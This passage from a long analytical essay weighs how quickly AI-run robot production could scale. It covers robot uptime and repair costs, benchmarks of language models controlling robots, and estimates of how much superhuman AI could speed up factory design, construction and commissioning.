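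Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers. In March 2025 he called it "a few-years-away problem".

### Batteries, breakdowns and repair

Lee is more concerned about energy use, reliability and repair costs than about robots' hands. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, and compares it with a human body that can work for decades.

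Battery life is the easiest of these to fix. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours per charge, while shifts last 8 to 12 hours, and suggests swapping batteries or fast charging during breaks. If a swap takes five minutes every three hours, the robot loses less than 3% of its time, though the owner has to buy spare batteries. Using wheels instead of legs also helps. The Stanford robot has a 12-hour battery, and the Siemens robot ran for more than eight hours.

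Breakdowns are a bigger problem because factory work is often done in sequence. On a line that runs 500 hours a month, a robot with 99% uptime is down for five hours, and one with 99.99% uptime for three minutes. Suppose a line has 50 robots in a row, with no stock of half-finished parts between them. If each has 99% uptime and they fail independently, all 50 are working about 60% of the time. At 99.99% each, all 50 are working 99.5% of the time. A factory might therefore insist on 99.99%, although buffer stocks and spare robots would let it accept less.

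AgiBot reports a 99.99% success rate, but that figure doesn't measure uptime, since a robot can do nearly every task correctly and still lose a day to repairs. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told Tech Briefs that it cares most about uptime, performance and reliability, but the article, *From Simulation to Shop Floor*, doesn't include an uptime figure from the company. City News Service reports that the average time between failures at ZhaoFeng has "met required standards" but doesn't give the figure.

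The pilots have also been too short to settle Lee's question. Even if the BMW robot had run for 1,250 hours without breaking down, that would show with 95% confidence only that failures come more than about 400 hours apart on average, assuming they are equally likely at any time. A robot working around the clock reaches 400 hours in about two and a half weeks. Wear weakens the evidence further, because a gearbox can work perfectly for 1,250 hours and fail at 3,000.

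Nobody has good data on robot repair costs. Todd's estimates assume that a $10,000 robot lasts three years on average without much maintenance, so wear costs about a third of the purchase price each year. A critic compared the robot to a car driven 20 hours a day, which would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average. Todd had guessed that car maintenance costs less than 10% of the purchase price a year, so at 22 times the mileage it could reach 220%. The comparison is rough, because robots don't wear out the way cars do and the 10% was meant as an upper limit. Todd accepted that his hardware costs could be too low by a factor of two.

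The table applies both rates to a robot that runs all 8,760 hours of the year. It also includes a $100,000 robot, a price near the bottom of the current range of 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna in a study that Centrum.cz cites. In the last column, the robot is assumed to take two and a half times as long as a skilled worker, as at ZhaoFeng.

| Robot price | Upkeep rate | Upkeep per year | Per hour of running | Per hour of skilled work replaced |
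|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 33% | $3,300 | $0.40 | $1 |
| $10,000 | 220% | $22,000 | $2.50 | $6 |
| $100,000 | 33% | $33,000 | $4 | $9 |
| $100,000 | 220% | $220,000 | $25 | $63 |

The cheaper robot costs less than a $30-an-hour worker at either rate, but the expensive one does so only if Todd's lower rate is right. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, but he leaves out repairs and assumes the robot works at human speed. With upkeep at 220% and ZhaoFeng's pace, payback would take about nine months.

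The repair rate also limits how many robots an industry can keep running. If a dollar of repairs takes as much factory capacity as a dollar of new robots, an industry making a billion robots a year could sustain three billion at the lower rate, but only about 450 million at the higher one. Repairs need workers too. If half of the $22,000 a year spent on repairing each robot went to technicians at $30 an hour, one technician could look after only five or six robots, so a factory full of robots would still need many people until robots could repair each other. Lee told Cotra that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage with robots that broke down every week, but he thinks it would need tens of millions.

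## Whether human-level AI could control those robots

A durable robot is no use to a factory until something can operate it well. Binder's estimate adds no time for this step, so it depends on his argument that human-level AI could operate the robots well from the start.

### The argument from remote work

Binder's argument runs as follows:

- Human-level AI can do every job that a person can do remotely at a computer.
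- Some of those jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, take real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning.
- So human-level AI has these abilities.
- Anything that has these abilities can run a machine, if it has a machine to run.
- So human-level AI can control robots.

He defines human-level AI as AI that can do all remote work, so the argument holds only if remote work requires these abilities and they are enough to run a machine.

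Engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move, but not real-time control. An engineer can spend a morning on one bracket, and an animator can redo a movement until it looks right, whereas a robot has only a fraction of a second to tighten its grip when a part starts to slip.

Some remote jobs need quick reactions, such as flying drones, performing surgery from a distance, and teleoperating humanoid robots. If these jobs count, an AI that can do every remote job can control a robot as well as a human operator can. But robot control then becomes part of the definition of human-level AI, so the years it takes to achieve are not counted in the lag.

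Such jobs are also a tiny share of paid remote work. AI could take over nearly all programming, accounting and customer service without being able to control a robot well enough to plug in a cable. Suppose it does 99% of paid remote work by 2030 but learns to operate machines only in 2033. Someone who dates human-level AI to 2030 would have to add three years to Binder's estimate, but someone who dates it to 2033 would not.

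Another argument also supports his conclusion. Robotics engineers do much of their work at a computer, so human-level AI could do it too, and could train a separate, faster controller for each robot so that the AI itself wouldn't need quick reactions. This argument is harder to dispute, but it means that controlling robots would require an engineering project that takes time and needs tests on real robots.

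### How today's robots turn an instruction into movement

Many of the most capable robots already use a separate fast controller. If someone tells one of them to put a cup in the sink, it works roughly like this:

1. A planner, which is a language model that can also process images, splits the job into short steps, such as grasping the cup by its handle.
2. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a smaller and faster neural network, takes the current step and the latest camera images and outputs motor commands, such as joint angles and gripper positions.
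3. The planner checks new images and either moves to the next step or has the VLA try again.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fast network in Helix, the system that runs Figure's humanoids, works at 200 cycles a second. Helix's planner has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading language models. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) infer from the planner's size that the fast network is the weaker half of the system. If a small planner is good enough for demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher, a more capable one wouldn't help much yet.

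Engineers usually train the fast network by imitation. A person teleoperates the robot while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands, and the network learns to predict the next command. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward, such as points for lifting a part. Real robots are slow and break, so much of this practice takes place in simulation. The trained network then has to work on a real robot, whose arms sag and cameras drift out of position.

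Data is scarce because nobody has recorded physical work on the scale at which people have written text. An hour of demonstration takes an hour of an operator's time, and today's sensors miss much of what a worker's hand feels. Still, a million hours at $30 an hour would cost $30 million in wages and occupy 500 robots for a year of single shifts. AI companies could easily afford that. Nobody knows whether a million hours would be enough or a thousand times too few.

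Language models can also produce some of the data. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), a language model writes programs that solve tasks in a simulator. These programs use information that a real robot wouldn't have. Recordings of the successful runs are then used to train π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The VLA receives only what a real robot's cameras and joint sensors would provide. No operator has to demonstrate the tasks, but the method works only for tasks that a program can already solve in simulation.

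Trained networks can also be narrow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested MolmoAct, a VLA that does well on a standard set of simulated kitchen tasks, on three new tasks in scenes from that set. MolmoAct completed none of them. This limitation matters little for a robot that loads the same part for years, but a manufacturing industry with many thousands of different jobs would need either far more data or a controller that can handle new tasks.

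### Language models in direct control

A general language model might be that controller. Zhang and colleagues tested whether one could control a robot without a VLA. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, 50 attempts at each of 42 simulated tabletop tasks. At each turn, it saw three camera views and chose where the robot's grippers should go next, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 trained robot models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9%.

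The comparison slightly favours Astra because it also received a written description of each task and how it was scored. The results by type of task, in per cent of attempts, are more informative than the average. DM0.5 was the best of the trained models.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with variation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 5.5 |
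| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 14.7 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 4.6 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 6.9 |

This pattern resembles Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to the senses and movement having evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over very little time. People find movement easy because they don't notice the difficult processing behind it.

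Astra solved an arithmetic problem with blocks in 40% of attempts, while the best of the trained models never solved it. But Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best trained model did in 59% of attempts. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the correct tile but never completed the task, while one of the trained models succeeded in 90% of attempts.

As an objection to Binder, the paradox shows that an AI can be very good at remote work and still be clumsy, but not how long the clumsiness will last. Moravec was describing computers that ran hand-written rules. Vision, which was on his list of hard problems, improved quickly once networks learned from large amounts of data, and Binder thinks manipulation is now following the same course. But vision networks could learn from the internet's photographs, and no equivalent store of recorded touch and force exists.

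Zhang's team also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements and damaged the equipment. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reported more success with a guard that limited how far an arm could move in one action. Nine leading models controlled a real two-armed robot on six tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and standing bottles upright. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. Unfinished work earned partial credit.

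Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, with Claude Opus 5.5 just behind. Few attempts finished the whole task. The models usually identified the right next step, but they ran out of actions or made mistakes they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen cap so that it shot out of reach.

Reasoning sometimes made up for a missing sense of touch. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or had closed on nothing. Stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, while weaker ones relied on the reading and wasted actions trying again to grasp a bowl they already held.

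These scores are approximate because Astra graded the video of every attempt, including its own. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of thirteen AI judges of robot work. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Slow reactions

Neither the fastest nor the cheapest model in Leet's experiment could compete with a factory worker. The fastest took 1.1 minutes per subtask, such as putting one object in a safe, which a person does in seconds. Its computing cost $4.51 per subtask, or about $245 an hour. The cheapest model cost about $5 an hour but completed only 14 subtasks in that time.

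Legged robots need much quicker reactions than a fixed arm does. Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would have to send about 83 commands a second to keep a legged robot balanced. Current language models send one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. To remove the speed problem, Berman and colleagues tested models on 40 kitchen tasks with a simulated robot arm and paused the simulator while each model generated its output. Even then, the models completed only 0% to 5.5% of attempts, so slowness was not the main reason for failure.

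A model can also write a program that controls the robot at full speed. Several models in the same experiments wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, the test's target. None got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

Programs have done much better with robot arms. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes a program for an arm, studies images of what went wrong, repairs the program and saves the fix for later tasks. On a simulated benchmark, recording each run and reusing saved fixes raised the success rate from 14% to 62%, and a search over many program variants added 10 points. Developers of such systems report much higher success rates than have been published for networks trained on demonstrations, at least on benchmarks that vary the tasks.

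These results are the best evidence for the version of Binder's argument in which AI builds the controller. But Li and colleagues also point out that robot programs are harder to test than ordinary software. Software usually comes with automatic tests that a programmer can run after every change with almost no effort. Testing a robot program requires a simulator, which may be wrong, or a trial that takes up a real robot, and someone has to judge whether the trial succeeded. An AI that writes code a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for the trials.

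### Learning on the job

Human workers learn a new factory job by practising it, and Binder counts this kind of learning among the abilities that remote work requires. Today's models do it only over short periods. Berman and colleagues deleted most of the record of a model's earlier steps in a task, and most models' results barely changed, which suggests that the models had been relying on their last few steps. Practice runs helped models steer a simulated robot down a simple L-shaped hallway, but on a longer course, two of the strongest models never succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

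Showing Astra an example didn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one demonstration of each task, with the objects in different positions, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%. With a demonstration described in words, it fell to 12.9%. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the example that didn't fit the new scene. It did better at correcting itself during an attempt. When they shifted every movement by about 10 cm in a random direction, it still picked up the object in three of eight attempts.

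None of this refutes Binder, who is writing about AI that doesn't exist yet. Today's models can't do all remote work either, partly because they learn so little from experience. His argument would be much weaker if language models kept getting better at office work but not at running robots.

### Whether better language models run robots better

So far, most evidence shows AI and robot control improving together. *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Anthropic's Claude models could help people with no robotics experience. Eight Anthropic employees, randomly split into two teams of four, had a day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. With only two teams, this is weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

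In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. It took under 10 minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, such as connecting to the dog's camera. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Anthropic had not trained the model specially for robotics.

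But Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked it in roughly the right direction, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had failed in the same way, although people could nudge the ball back when they steered the dog by hand. So people who can do a physical task can't necessarily write a program that does it, and an AI that only matches their programming skill may fail at the same point. A more experienced researcher did write a program that worked, which suggests the obstacle was a lack of expertise.

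The set-up work matters too, since a factory's machines come from many makers and don't share a way to connect. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic released an early version of a standard for linking AI to laboratory and factory equipment.

Other comparisons between older and newer models point the same way. Berman and colleagues found that a combined score for many simulated robots rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. In Leet and colleagues' experiment, the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend covers only four months, and it can't continue for long because the best model already scores 48.4% out of a possible 100%. The record speed rose 4.4-fold in 57 days, but the fastest model ran on a premium service and cost almost twice as much per subtask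 as the model that held the record at the start of that period.

Some results show little or no gain. Claude's navigation scores hardly changed across three successive versions, Opus 4.5 to 4.7, and letting a model think for longer made little difference to most of Berman's results. When a language model supervised MolmoAct on the standard kitchen tasks, the pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse as a supervisor than two older versions because it overruled good advice too often. But it completed a significant share of the new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do.

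Training a language model specially for robots may not help either. Andon Labs, which tests AI in real settings, built *Butter-Bench* around a small wheeled robot with no arms, to test only the planner. The robot had to find a delivery, work out which bag held the butter, take it to someone and wait until they picked it up. Three people using the same controls averaged 95%. Sharrock and colleagues ran each task five times per model, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini adapted for planning robots' actions, averaged 27%.

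That comparison is imperfect because Google doesn't say which Gemini model it adapted, and the robotics version responds about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adaptation might have improved a weaker model without bringing it up to the level of the stronger one. None of the models detected that the person they were looking for had moved, which is more a failure of common sense than of movement. The models date from 2025, and nobody has published a repeat of the test with current ones.

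*Gym-Anything for Robotics* reports the hardest recent test, in which three leading models completed none of 25 simulated tasks designed to resemble real physical work. On an easier set of 25, Opus 5.5 succeeded 32% of the time. Success rates were lower for robots with more degrees of freedom, which suggests that models would have more trouble controlling humanoids with five-fingered hands than simple arms on wheels.

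Better language models have therefore improved robot control, but more in understanding scenes and instructions than in making precise contact. If that continues, human-level AI will at first be able to tell a robot what to do in almost any factory but still need a trained controller to fit parts together.

### The years that depend on it

The published estimates treat this step in very different ways.

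| Estimate | Assumption about control | Time allowed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | Comes with human-level AI | None |
| Shulman, 2023 | Superintelligence runs existing hardware very well | None after superintelligence |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence works it out while factories convert | Part of one year |
| Todd | Robots can already do many jobs | Outside the estimate |
| Forethought | AI already uses robots as well as people use their bodies | Outside the estimate |
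| Cotra | Companies train it alongside other AI skills | Part of the 10 years to self-sufficient AI |
| Lee | AI might have the skill within 10 years, but bodies will lag | Less than the wait for bodies |

Self-driving cars are the best precedent for a long delay. According to Lee, Waymo took about a decade to go from handling 99% of cases to having a system that works. If factory robots took a similar decade after human-level AI arrives, Todd's five-year estimate would become fifteen years. Binder's first doubling of electricity would also take well over the four years he estimates, because it depends on robots to build power plants.

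A delay of a decade is probably too long. Waymo had human engineers, while this delay begins when AI can do engineers' work. A driving error can also kill someone, whereas a robot that drops a part behind a safety fence can usually try again, so factories can start with less reliable robots. But zero looks too short, because the best general model does badly at precise work and a new controller needs many physical trials. The delay would overlap with factory building, though owners are unlikely to order a hundred million robots before the first few thousand can do a job.

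## How much superhuman AI would speed up engineering

Robots that can do factory work must themselves be made in factories. Engineers design a plant, contractors build it, and then a team spends months getting the machines to work together, a stage called commissioning. AI that outperforms the best engineers should shorten this work, but published estimates differ on how much.

### The assumed speed-ups

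Two of the estimates assume no speed-up. Binder leaves out new technology because an economy that can manufacture its own workers can grow without new ideas. He expects the assumption of no new technology to fail within a few doublings, once AI minds far outnumber human ones. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They think that if demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Kokotajlo expects at least a hundred times that output in a third of the time.

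Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, for two reasons. Advanced AI could help manage factory construction, and the first humanoids could build more factories around the clock. Only the first reason is about intelligence. Working around the clock gives about four times the hours of a 40-hour week, which falls within his range. The real gain would be smaller, because some sites already work in shifts and longer hours don't make concrete set faster.

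Kokotajlo's estimate implies a fivefold speed-up, from five years without superintelligence to one year with it. He argues that superintelligence would need far less on-the-job experience than a human company does, especially if it could study two decades of data from firms such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Ford and SpaceX. SpaceX also seems to him to work about five times faster than Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, and he takes this as evidence that a much better-run company can pull ahead despite physical bottlenecks. He thinks superintelligence would be at least as far above Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as Musk is above typical competitors.

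The rocket comparison shows that a slow company can become much faster, but leaves open whether an already fast company could too. Tesla, another Musk company, took its Shanghai plant from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, according to Denain and Rivière. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to about seven weeks. Kokotajlo's scenario without superintelligence may also be too fast. Todd replied that a fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, but that the scenario's tenfold annual growth was more than industry managed in World War II. If that scenario took ten years instead of five, the same speed-up would give a lag of two years.

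Forethought expects AI control to make the number of robots double 2 to 4 times faster. Davidson and Hadshar start with a twofold gain from making individual workers as good as the best ones and a threefold gain from running firms as well as the best firms. They reduce the combined sixfold gain because new factories are hard to build quickly. The threefold gain is based on studies in which firms two standard deviations above average were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.

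Those studies measure how much a firm produces from its workers and equipment, not how fast it can build a new plant. The two are equivalent if factories mostly make more factories, because a plant with twice the output can copy itself in half the time. But that stops being true once building a plant takes longer than producing its parts.

| Estimate | Assumed speed-up | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
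| Todd | 2 to 10 times | The scale-up, compared with the fastest in history |
| Kokotajlo | About 5 times | Time to reach a billion robots a year |
| Forethought | 2 to 4 times | Time for robots to double in number |
| Binder | None | Growth with 2017 methods |
| Denain and Rivière | None | Robot production under human managers |

### Why faster design gives a smaller overall gain

Suppose a new plant takes 24 months: 6 for design, 12 for building and 6 for commissioning. If AI makes design 10 times faster, building 2 times faster and commissioning 1.5 times faster, the total falls to 6/10 + 12/2 + 6/1.5 = 0.6 + 6 + 4 = 10.6 months. The whole project is then about 2.3 times faster, even though design is 10 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, the principle that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the gain for the whole job.

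| Change to the example | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 months | 2.3 times |
| Instant design | 10 months | 2.4 times |
| Commissioning 3 times faster | 8.6 months | 2.8 times |
| Building 4 times faster | 7.6 months | 3.2 times |
| Both of these | 5.6 months | 4.3 times |

Once design takes less than a month, making the designers smarter saves less than another month unless they also find ways to shorten the other two stages. A tenfold overall speedup, the top of Todd's range, would mean finishing the whole programme in 2.4 months. If design took 0.6 months, the other two stages would have to take 1.8 months instead of 18.

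Kokotajlo's plan allows a week for design and six months for refitting factories, so design takes about 4% of the total time. Six months is not an especially bold estimate for the refit, because Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit of an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months with human engineers. His bolder assumption is that by the end of the six months, the refitted factories would be making a new kind of product at a rate of a million a year.

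The example overstates the speedup because design isn't all thinking. If two of the six months are spent testing prototypes, and testing gets only twice as fast, design takes 1.4 months instead of 0.6 and the overall gain falls to 2.1 times. The example also leaves out some possible gains. A better design can make a plant easier to build, for instance if an AI chooses a layout with fewer parts or has a supplier assemble and test whole sections before shipping them. The stages can also overlap, as they already do in many projects.

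### What more intelligence can't hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. The AI he describes works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. At 100 times human speed, design in the example would take about two days, but the plant would still take 10 months.

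The first two limits matter a lot for robots. Suppose a gearbox tends to fail after 3,000 hours of use. Reaching that point takes 125 days of continuous running, however capable the engineer is. Testing a thousand gearboxes at once reveals rare early failures, but it still takes 125 days to see what happens at hour 3,000. If the design needs three rounds of testing, each based on the results of the last, the testing alone takes just over a year.

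Engineers already shorten these tests by running parts hotter or under heavier loads so that they wear out sooner. If that made each test five times faster, three rounds would take 75 days. But they then need to know how wear under these conditions relates to wear in normal use, and for a new design they may have to run some slow tests to find out. A more capable AI could probably get more from each test, or predict wear well enough to skip some of them.

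Amodei expects this pattern in general. He thinks other factors will limit intelligence heavily at first, and that it will increasingly find ways around them, although physical laws stay fixed. In the plant example, the first factory might take 10.6 months and a later one, designed from the start for quick assembly and testing, 5.6 months. A single speed-up for the whole period therefore leaves out much of the change over time, and an estimate that starts with the first plants should probably use a speed-up near the bottom of the published range.

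He also suggests ways to tell whether a field has high returns to intelligence. In biology, he notes that a small number of people make many of the important discoveries, and that some discoveries could have come decades earlier. He concludes that more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold. Kokotajlo's point about Musk is like the first observation, since Musk has run several unusually fast companies. But a discovery in biology can be one good idea, whereas making a billion robots a year requires thousands of plants and suppliers that all work.

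### What anyone has measured

Few studies have measured how much time AI saves in mechanical design, planning production steps and commissioning. Current language models help more with basic calculations and early concepts than with arranging parts in space. When AI agents can carry out a routine design procedure, an engineer still has to check the results, which uses up some of the time saved.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* is one of the few direct comparisons, though it covers robot programming rather than factory design. Claude Opus 4.7 did the set-up at least 18 times faster than novices using an older Claude model. That is more than the assumed tenfold design gain in the plant example, but Opus 4.7 never finished the whole job.

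Physical practice is harder to speed up. At the ZhaoFeng plant's usual pace, one robot would take about 150 hours to do the 15,000 practice grasps that the plant's robots needed. Several robots could share the practice, and an AI that learned ten times as much from each grasp would need only about 15 hours with one robot.

### Learning by doing: a one-time gain or a steeper curve

The learning curve also depends on how much more AI would learn from each attempt. In an online discussion of the Forethought paper, a commenter argued that superintelligence should need fewer doublings of production to halve the cost of a robot, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience.

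Davidson replied that he would expect a one-time gain. If superintelligence learns ten times as much from each robot it makes, costs fall as if the industry had made ten times as many robots. After that, each doubling of the number of robots made cuts costs by the same percentage as before. In his example, an industry that would have needed 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month would reach it at 10 billion with superintelligence.

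The table compares the two views, starting from a cumulative total of 100,000 robots and a cost of $100,000 each. With ordinary learning, the cost halves every three doublings of cumulative production. In the next column, each new robot yields as much learning as ten did before. In the last column, the cost halves every one and a half doublings.

| Robots ever made | Ordinary learning | One-time tenfold gain | Curve twice as steep |
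|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $79,000 | $45,000 | $63,000 |
| 800,000 | $50,000 | $24,000 | $25,000 |
| 6.4 million | $25,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| 100 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

The one-time gain saves more at first, but the steeper curve overtakes it after about three doublings. By 100 million robots, the steeper curve has reached the $1,000 to $2,000 that Todd considers a plausible eventual cost for a machine using about a tenth of a car's materials, so the cost probably couldn't keep falling at that rate for much longer.

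Early doublings matter most for the lag because they take the longest. With ordinary learning and a first doubling of one year, the sixteen doublings to a billion robots a year take about 6 years. If Davidson's gain applied in full from the start, each doubling would be about 2.2 times faster and together they would take under 3 years. With a curve twice as steep, so that the pace quadruples after every third doubling, the sixteen doublings would take about 4 years. On these numbers, Davidson's view gives the shorter lag, although it sounds more cautious. It also requires the first doubling to take under six months, which is hard to reconcile with a plant that takes 10.6 months to design, build and commission.

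Davidson's main objection to a steeper curve was that superintelligence's advantage over people would have to keep growing, for example from learning ten times as much from each robot to learning more than a thousand times as much. He saw no reason for that. The commenter replied that the advantage does grow this way when people reach a plateau. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works the first time, while earlier societies might have needed a thousand failed attempts.

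Davidson agreed that AI might keep improving past the point where people stop, but he regarded this as the same curve with a higher ceiling. He also allowed that superintelligence might invent better ways of developing technology, as people did with the scientific method. The advantage could then be as large as 10,000 to 1, and it would look like a steeper curve if it arrived gradually.

By the end of the exchange, Davidson and the commenter disagreed mainly about the later doublings. Neither had data on AI, and data on human firms might not show who was right. Both expected some carmakers' costs to fall faster with volume than others', but Davidson thought the differences would disappear over a large enough increase in production.

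### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of what an industry learns stays with its workers, who may never have written it down. Lee's example of the chip plants whose staff all vanish relies on this tacit knowledge. He says thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

Cotra replied that companies will profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that AI could otherwise learn the work by trial and error. Lee questioned whether the profit would be large. He assumed that most routine work in chip plants is already automated and that the remaining staff are there partly to fix broken machines, so replacing them would save some salaries without making the plant much faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese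 company that makes most of them, can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable. He suggested that the main obstacle to building them might be the difficulty of moving Taiwanese know-how to America. If so, that strengthens Cotra's case that companies will pay to capture this know-how.

Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that the incentive is weaker further up the supply chain, where thousands of industries make parts and materials that few people think about. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work after training on a very wide range of tasks. That would require broad physical skill, which today's models lack.

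Lee's example is harder than what most manufacturers would face. In the scenarios that Todd, Forethought and Binder describe, the staff are still there, and AI can watch them work and ask them questions. Collecting their tacit knowledge would still take time, and they may need persuading to share it. Kokotajlo's plan could run into trouble because it draws on the private records of several companies, some of them competitors. The companies might refuse to share these records, which would also leave out much of what their workers know.

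Trial and error is slower in some industries than others. A silicon wafer can spend two or three months in a chip plant, so ten attempts in sequence would take about two years, although a plant can try many settings at once. Feedback is quicker for mechanical parts. Denain and Rivière note that making the precision gearboxes in robots' joints doesn't need clean rooms, and that Chinese makers improve them faster than their Japanese rivals partly because suppliers, robot makers and customers are close together.

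An AI system that has learned to run one plant can also be copied to the next. A human technician in Arizona has to learn separately how to fix a machine that a colleague in Taiwan can already fix, often by working beside someone who knows how. The second plant will still have its own faults, but its AI operators can start with everything learned at the first, so commissioning should take less time even if construction doesn't.

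## Human workers directed by AI before robots are ready

Today's factory workers have much of the know-how that AI would need, and AI could direct them long before it has robots able to replace them. In Forethought's account, Davidson and Hadshar place this stage before robot factories. They think it could in principle spread quickly because it requires only better software, though the speed would depend on regulation and how readily people adapt.

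Workers would wear a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone, and AI would watch the work and tell them what to do next or what to do differently. AI could also use the recordings to find where a plant loses time, then change the plant's layout or the order of its steps. On a complicated project, it could follow everyone at once and revise the plan when one team fell behind.

Shulman described much the same arrangement to Patel in 2023. Someone with no training would put on a headset and follow instructions from an AI that understands the job. He argued that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, not moving their hands. He thought a rich country could have about ten times as much manual labour if AI made those decisions and office workers moved into manual jobs.

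### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms, and a twofold gain from having more manual workers, then round twelve down to ten. They apply the first two gains to robot doubling times as well. The tenfold gain comes only once, because people can only work so efficiently.

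Their evidence on workers includes the wages of American labourers, which range from $13 to $26 an hour, so someone in the middle who rose to the top would earn only about 1.4 times as much. They also cite two studies of how much output varies among people in the same job. One implies that a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker, and the other implies 1.9 times.

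In *It does not matter how hard you work*, Sheveleva, Jones and Harris (2023) studied 540 people unpacking deliveries in a British retailer's warehouse. With products of average difficulty, the top tenth of workers were 1.9 times as productive as the bottom tenth. The product made a bigger difference, as the average worker was 4.6 times as productive with the easiest tenth of products as with the hardest tenth. Lasting differences between workers explained only 12% of the variation in speed, while the product being unpacked explained more than half.

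Three standard deviations above average is roughly the best worker in 740. Bringing the average worker up to only the top tenth would make them about 1.4 times as productive. Even that may be too much to expect from instructions, because the lasting differences between workers reflect dexterity and motivation as well as skill, and the warehouse already paid bonuses for speed. An AI could gain something by assigning people the products they handle best, but someone would still have to unpack the awkward ones.

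Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a threefold gain for firms assumes that the average firm reaches two standard deviations above average, the level of about the best firm in 44. They use three standard deviations for workers but only two for firms because AI can improve planning much faster than it can replace equipment. In narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 2.9 times as much output from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th, so bringing the average plant up to the 90th percentile would multiply its output by about 1.7.

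Some of the productivity gap between plants may have little to do with bad management. *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries* explores the idea that a burst of innovation widens the gap by attracting new firms that experiment, and that a shakeout later narrows it. AI might shorten the experiments, but a plant trying an unproven process has no best practice to copy.

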